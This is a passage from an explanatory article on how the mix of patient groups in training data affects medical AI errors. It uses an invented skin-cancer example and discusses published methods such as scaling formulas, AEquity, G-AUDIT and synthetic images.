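where *n*_g is the number of training examples from the group and *n* is the total. Only the group's own examples reduce the first term, which might reflect learning what melanoma looks like on dark skin. Examples from any group reduce the second, which might reflect learning to find the edge of a lesion. The last term, δ, remains however much data the developers collect. If σ is zero, the group's share doesn't matter, and if τ is zero, other people's photographs don't help.

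Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on five datasets, including skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which they divided by patient age into under 55 and 55 or over. They first kept the size of the training set fixed and varied each group's share. The overall error on the skin images rose sharply when older patients made up less than 20% of the set. Across the middle range of shares, overall error barely changed in any dataset, although the errors for individual groups could change considerably.

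They then varied both counts and fitted the formula. For older patients, the second term was close to zero, so images of younger patients seemed to improve performance on this group very little. Performance on younger patients improved with images of both groups. The fitted curves followed the main trends, but a range of parameter values could fit the same results, so the researchers warn against reading much into any single value.

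The formula also assumes that extra data never harm performance. One ISIC study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. When the researchers left those images out, the AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

### 1,000 photographs of dark skin, or 1,000 at random

Suppose the developers of the skin model can afford 1,000 more photographs. For illustration, let σ² be 2, τ² be 4, *p* and *q* be 0.5, and δ be 0.05 for both skin tones. These values are invented. The predicted error on dark skin is currently

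2/√800 + 4/√20,000 + 0.05 ≈ 0.071 + 0.028 + 0.05 = 14.9%.

| Photographs added | Dark skin in the dataset | Error on dark skin | Error on lighter skin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 800 | 14.9% | 9.3% |
| 1,000 at random from the same sources | 840 | 14.7% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 at random from the clinic's patients | 1,000 | 14.1% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 of dark skin | 1,800 | 12.5% | 9.2% |

Adding 1,000 photographs of dark skin reduces the error on dark skin by 2.4 percentage points, about ten times as much as adding 1,000 random photographs from the same sources, and barely increases the error for lighter-skinned patients. A second 1,000 would reduce the error on dark skin by only another 1.0 point.

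The result depends heavily on σ². If σ² were 0.2 for dark skin, the error for that group would start at 8.5%, and adding 1,000 photographs of dark skin would lower it by only 0.3 points. The counts are the same for either value of σ², so they can't be used to tell which value is more accurate.

Developers can estimate the parameters by training on subsets of the data they already have. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with pilot samples of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres. They used the fitted formula to choose the mix with the lowest predicted error for the worse-off genre. On average, this mix did better for that genre than equal numbers or the population's shares, without raising the overall error. But one genre's recommended share varied between pilots, from almost zero to 4% for a new dataset the same size as the pilot, and from almost zero to 82% for one eight times as large.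 It would be safer to collect photographs in small batches and refit the formula after each batch.

### Gaps that more data will not close

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits the error gap between two groups into three parts. The split uses the prediction that most models of the same kind would make for each patient if each model were trained on a different random training set.

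Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the recorded information. Bias is the error that arises because the majority verdict differs from that best prediction. Variance comes from individual models disagreeing with the majority. (Disagreement lowers the error where the majority is wrong, so the variance term subtracts those cases.) For groups 0 and 1,

gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|.

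Of the three, only variance reliably shrinks with more data from the group. A training set with 40 malignant lesions on dark skin may happen to contain mostly unusual ones, but a set with 4,000 is much less likely to. Noise stays the same because more photographs of other patients add no information about a blurred lesion. Developers would have to measure something else, such as how long the lesion has been there. Bias persists if the model is too simple to fit both groups, so the remedy is a more flexible model. (A flexible model's bias can also shrink as the data grow.)

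In the invented example, both skin tones have the same δ, so enough photographs of dark skin could close the gap. If δ were 8% for dark skin and 5% for lighter skin, a gap of 3 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on US census records by training a model to predict who earned over $50,000. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between the shares of high-earning men and women that the model missed fell by 40%. They estimated that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, compared with 54% of women and 46% of men in other occupations. They suggest that the recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case more detailed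 job categories could help.

Group size was a poor guide to error in predictions of hospital deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the total and White patients made up 70.8%. Error was highest for the 14.8% recorded as "Other".

Because bias and noise are hard to measure separately in images, the developers of the skin model could train it on 200, 400 and 800 photographs of dark skin, keeping the rest of the data fixed, and plot the error on dark skin each time. If the error is still falling at 800, more photographs should help. If the curve is flat, the problem is more likely to be the labels, the image quality or the model.

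### Predicting which shortages matter

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a sign of harm that would require less training to find. They retrained the last layer of partly trained models on 11 versions of a dataset, with a group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. They repeated this for many groups in chest X-rays, the HAM10000 skin images and online comments.

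For chest X-rays, models trained without older patients did as well on those patients as models trained only on them. For the skin images, accuracy on one source was almost 10% lower when the training set contained no images from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the original training data nor poor initial performance consistently predicted whether more examples would help.

The distance between two groups with the same diagnosis in the model's embeddings was a better predictor. Alloula and colleagues mainly measured this with the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They proved that if the distance is at most ε for each diagnosis, changing the mix can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. For example, if ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, the group's accuracy can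 change by at most 4 percentage points.

The proof assumes that the embeddings stay fixed. The relationship also held when the researchers retrained whole networks, although the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. In two large chest X-ray models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by X-ray angle or procedure type raised average accuracy across groups by 2 to 3 points.

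This separation is similar to the one that determines whether an MMD test can detect a shortage, but it compares patients with the same diagnosis. The skin developers could calculate it from their existing photographs, but they have only 40 malignant lesions on dark skin, and small samples tend to make groups look further apart than they are. Broad groupings can also mislead because, as Alloula and colleagues point out, a model that is insensitive to the share of white patients may still be sensitive to the mix of other ethnic groups.

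### Matching the population or equalising performance

Developers who can choose their mix of patients can use the scaling formula to set a target. If every group has the same *p*, average error is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(*p* + 1)), where γ is its share of the population. This usually gives small groups more than their population share. The table shows results for 20,000 photographs using the invented parameters, with average error weighted to reflect that 20% of the clinic's patients have dark skin.

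| Aim | Share with dark skin | Error on dark skin | Error on lighter skin | Average for the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the current dataset) | 4% | 14.9% | 9.3% | 10.40% |
| Match the clinic | 20% | 11.0% | 9.4% | 9.73% |
| Lowest average error | 28% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 9.70% |
| Equal error | 50% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.83% |

All three targets are far better than the current mix for dark-skinned patients, and the average error is nearly the same for each. The aims could conflict more sharply if one group were harder to learn. Borza and colleagues analysed a simple case in which one score predicts the outcome and the labels contain a different amount of noise for each group. The expected gap in error is

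√(2/π) × (σ₀/√*n*₀ − σ₁/√*n*₁),

where σ here is the standard deviation of a group's noise and *n* is its number of examples. The gap is zero when *n*₀/*n*₁ = σ₀²/σ₁². If the noise were twice as large for dark skin, equal performance would require four times as many photographs of dark skin as of lighter skin, or 80% of the dataset. The developers could also get that ratio by keeping their 800 photographs of dark skin and deleting all but 200 of the others. This would close the gap by making the model worse for lighter-skinned patients without helping anyone else, so a target for equality needs a target for accuracy alongside it.

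In experiments on health, education, lending, crime and income data, Borza and colleagues found that more representative datasets rarely gave fairer classifiers. With intensive-care records, they could equalise the AUC between age groups by changing the mix of groups in the data, but no mix did so for ethnicity or sex. Raising a group's share above its natural level could worsen performance for everyone when they did it by choosing which hospitals to sample instead of choosing individual patients. A hospital that treats many patients from one group may also differ in its other patients and in its care.

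In one set of income data, changing the mix of groups had little effect unless a group was almost absent. More complex models reduced the performance gap between men and women, and overall accuracy also tended to improve, except at the highest complexities.

Matching the population is reasonable when many people will use a dataset for purposes its makers can't foresee, or when the goal is to estimate how common something is. Borza and colleagues add that a representative dataset can make research more legitimate and trustworthy to the people it concerns. Equal performance is a better aim when the developers know the task and the kind of model, and errors would harm patients. The skin developers are in that position, so they should treat the clinic's 20% as a minimum and use the measured errors to decide how far to exceed it.

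### AEquity: collect more data or change the outcome

Developers may need to choose what data to collect before they have enough to train a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) introduced AEquity, which estimates from a small sample how easily a model can learn about each group.

AEquity attaches an autoencoder to the raw data or to a model's embeddings. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. The researchers train it on increasing numbers of examples from one group with one outcome, such as Black patients with pneumonia, and plot the reconstruction error against the number of examples. The shape of the curve gives a score, the base-2 logarithm of an estimated sample size. A higher score means that the group needs more or better examples. The researchers calculate the score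 for each group and for the groups combined, and use two rules:

1. If several outcomes could serve the same purpose, they choose the one with the smallest difference in score between groups.
2. For a given outcome, if combining the groups does not raise the score, they collect balanced data. If it does, they concentrate on the group that is harder to learn.

The first rule addresses a problem that more data can't fix. An algorithm that predicts health-care costs can be equally accurate for Black and White patients and still direct too little care to Black patients, because the health system has spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. The researchers applied AEquity to 1,024 patients, 3% of one such dataset. Among those at high risk by total cost, Black and White patients' scores differed by 0.47, equal to a 1.4-fold difference in sample size. When the researchers defined risk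 by the number of active chronic conditions instead, the difference was close to zero.

They also used 1,024 chest X-rays to decide how to assemble a training set of 30,000. They report that this narrowed the gap in AUC between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. The table shows a standard image network's AUCs for five of the nine findings.

| Finding | White patients, before | Black patients, before | White patients, after | Black patients, after |
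| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Consolidation | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

For the first three, Black patients' results improved and White patients' did not get worse. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because performance fell for White patients. For consolidation, the method cut the gap by 29%, but the network got worse for both groups. With a newer kind of network, the gap for pneumothorax also narrowed slightly while both groups' AUCs fell. The percentage reduction in a gap is therefore a poor measure of whether patients benefited.

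A third test, on a US health survey, seems inconsistent with the second rule. The researchers gave priority to Black participants when predicting death within five years, and report that this reduced the gap in AUC. But the published rule gives priority to the group with the higher score, which was White participants (7.0, compared with 6.6 for Black participants and 7.0 for the combined data). The result may still be sound, but the scores don't explain the choice of group. The researchers also preferred predicting death within five years to death within one year because the groups' scores were closer, but closer scores don't show which prediction is more useful.

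The skin developers could use AEquity to compare possible outcomes, such as a biopsy result and a dermatologist's opinion. But their 40 photographs of malignant lesions on dark skin are probably too few to give a reliable curve, since the smallest sample in the published tests was 400.

### G-AUDIT: shortcuts in the data

A model can also fail by learning a shortcut, a feature that is associated with the diagnosis in the training data but not elsewhere. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) developed G-AUDIT to find possible shortcuts before training. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reports that the team came from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, and that the study has since appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*.

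G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis:

utility = H(diagnosis) − H(diagnosis given the attribute),

where H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and the result includes a correction for chance. Detectability is how well a network can work out the attribute from the image. To measure it, the researchers divide the data into parts, train a network on all but one part, predict the attribute in the remaining part, and repeat until every image has a prediction. They do this separately for malignant and benign lesions so that the network can't infer the attribute from the disease. An attribute that scores highly on both measures is a possible shortcut.

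They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Part of the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's size has nothing to do with cancer, but it can reveal which camera or clinic produced the image, and some clinics see more cancer than others. The network could detect the original size even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions.

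To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how strongly it correlated with malignancy. They then tested the model on images where the relationship was reversed. For marks with about the same utility as year and image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was easy to see and the reversal was complete. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, used hundreds of trained models to show that the method could find almost imperceptible artefacts.

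A person still has to interpret the scores. Age has some utility partly because skin cancer is more common in older people, and a model may be right to use age. In hospital records, G-AUDIT ranked medical specialty as more informative than race or sex for two of three language tasks. But specialty and demographics overlap, since all the obstetric patients were women.

Skin colour's utility of 0.000 does not mean that ISIC has enough images of dark skin. If malignancy were equally common in both skin tones, the utility would be zero whether dark skin made up 40% or 0.4% of the images. A severe shortage can also make an attribute look safer because, before the correction for chance, its utility can't exceed its entropy, which is 0.24 bits for a group with 4% of the data and 0.01 bits for a group with 0.1%. An auditor therefore needs to count the images in each group to find shortages, as well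 as using G-AUDIT to find shortcuts.

The two problems can occur together. In the invented dataset, 5% of the photographs of dark skin show malignant lesions, compared with 21% of those of lighter skin, so a network could learn to treat dark skin as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Adding 1,000 photographs of benign lesions on dark skin would ease the shortage but make the network more likely to learn this association.

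### What to do about a shortfall

Collecting more examples from the group is the best-supported response when the group's error is still falling as data is added. After Buolamwini and Gebru's study, companies collected more faces from the groups their software had often misjudged. *Representation Matters* notes that this reduced the errors and often raised overall accuracy too. The developers of the skin model should look for malignant lesions on dark skin, preferably from several hospitals so that skin tone is not correlated with the camera used. They also need patients' consent. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can subject a group to extra surveillance, and that it can't fix labels that misrepresent the group.

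Developers who can't collect more examples of an under-represented group can give the existing ones more weight, but this makes estimates less precise. By a standard survey formula, 20,000 photographs weighted to match the clinic would estimate the model's average error there only as precisely as 12,000 photographs with the right mix. Another method, group distributionally robust optimization, trains the model to minimise the error of whichever group is doing worst. In *Representation Matters*, both methods helped most when a group was very scarce, but neither helped as much as a better mix of data. Group distributionally robust optimization worked better on the two image datasets. Weighting had little effect on two of the three other datasets and made results worse on the third.

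Generating synthetic examples is cheaper than finding patients. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, adapted an image generator to produce chest CT slices from a description of a patient's age, sex and COVID-19 status. They made 40,000 slices, with equal numbers for every combination of the three, and tested different ways to use them. The table gives results for ten groups defined by age and sex, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

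| Training data | Average across groups | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic slices, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices first, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Mixing the synthetic slices with only 500 real ones made the model worse. The synthetic slices worked best when the researchers trained the model on them first and then on real slices.

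These results probably overstate the benefit. The generator was trained on 62,829 other real slices, so the last row required far more than 585. From their description, Ibrahim and colleagues also appear to have tested the models on those same slices, so the synthetic images could have given the models information about the test patients. The generator was also weak on age. A separate classifier recovered the requested age group only about a third of the time, compared with a fifth for guessing. A generator trained on 40 malignant lesions on dark skin would have far less to learn from, and might produce variations on those 40 or put light-skin melanomas on darker backgrounds. Dermatologists should check its output, and the final test should use only real patients whose images were not used to train the generator.

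The developers could also narrow the model's intended use until they have better data. The Framingham Risk Score shows why this may be necessary. Doctors widely used it to predict heart disease, but almost everyone in the original study was white, and Borza and colleagues cite evidence that its predictions were inaccurate for other groups. When researchers recalculated the weights of the same risk factors using more diverse patients, the score worked about equally well across racial groups. Until then, restricting its use would have prevented some bad predictions, but only if doctors had followed the restriction. If the developers restricted the skin model in this way, the clinic would need another way to assess its dark-skinned patients.

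If the developers can't fix the shortage, they should at least record it. In a report on Garin and colleagues' 2023 study of medical-imaging competitions, Kennedy wrote that most of the datasets had no demographic data, so people who used the resulting algorithms could not tell whether the training data were representative. For the skin dataset, the developers could record that it has 40 malignant lesions on dark skin, that 20% of the clinic's patients have dark skin, and that nobody has measured the model's detection rate for this group with any precision. A hospital could use this record to decide whether to test the model on its own patients first.
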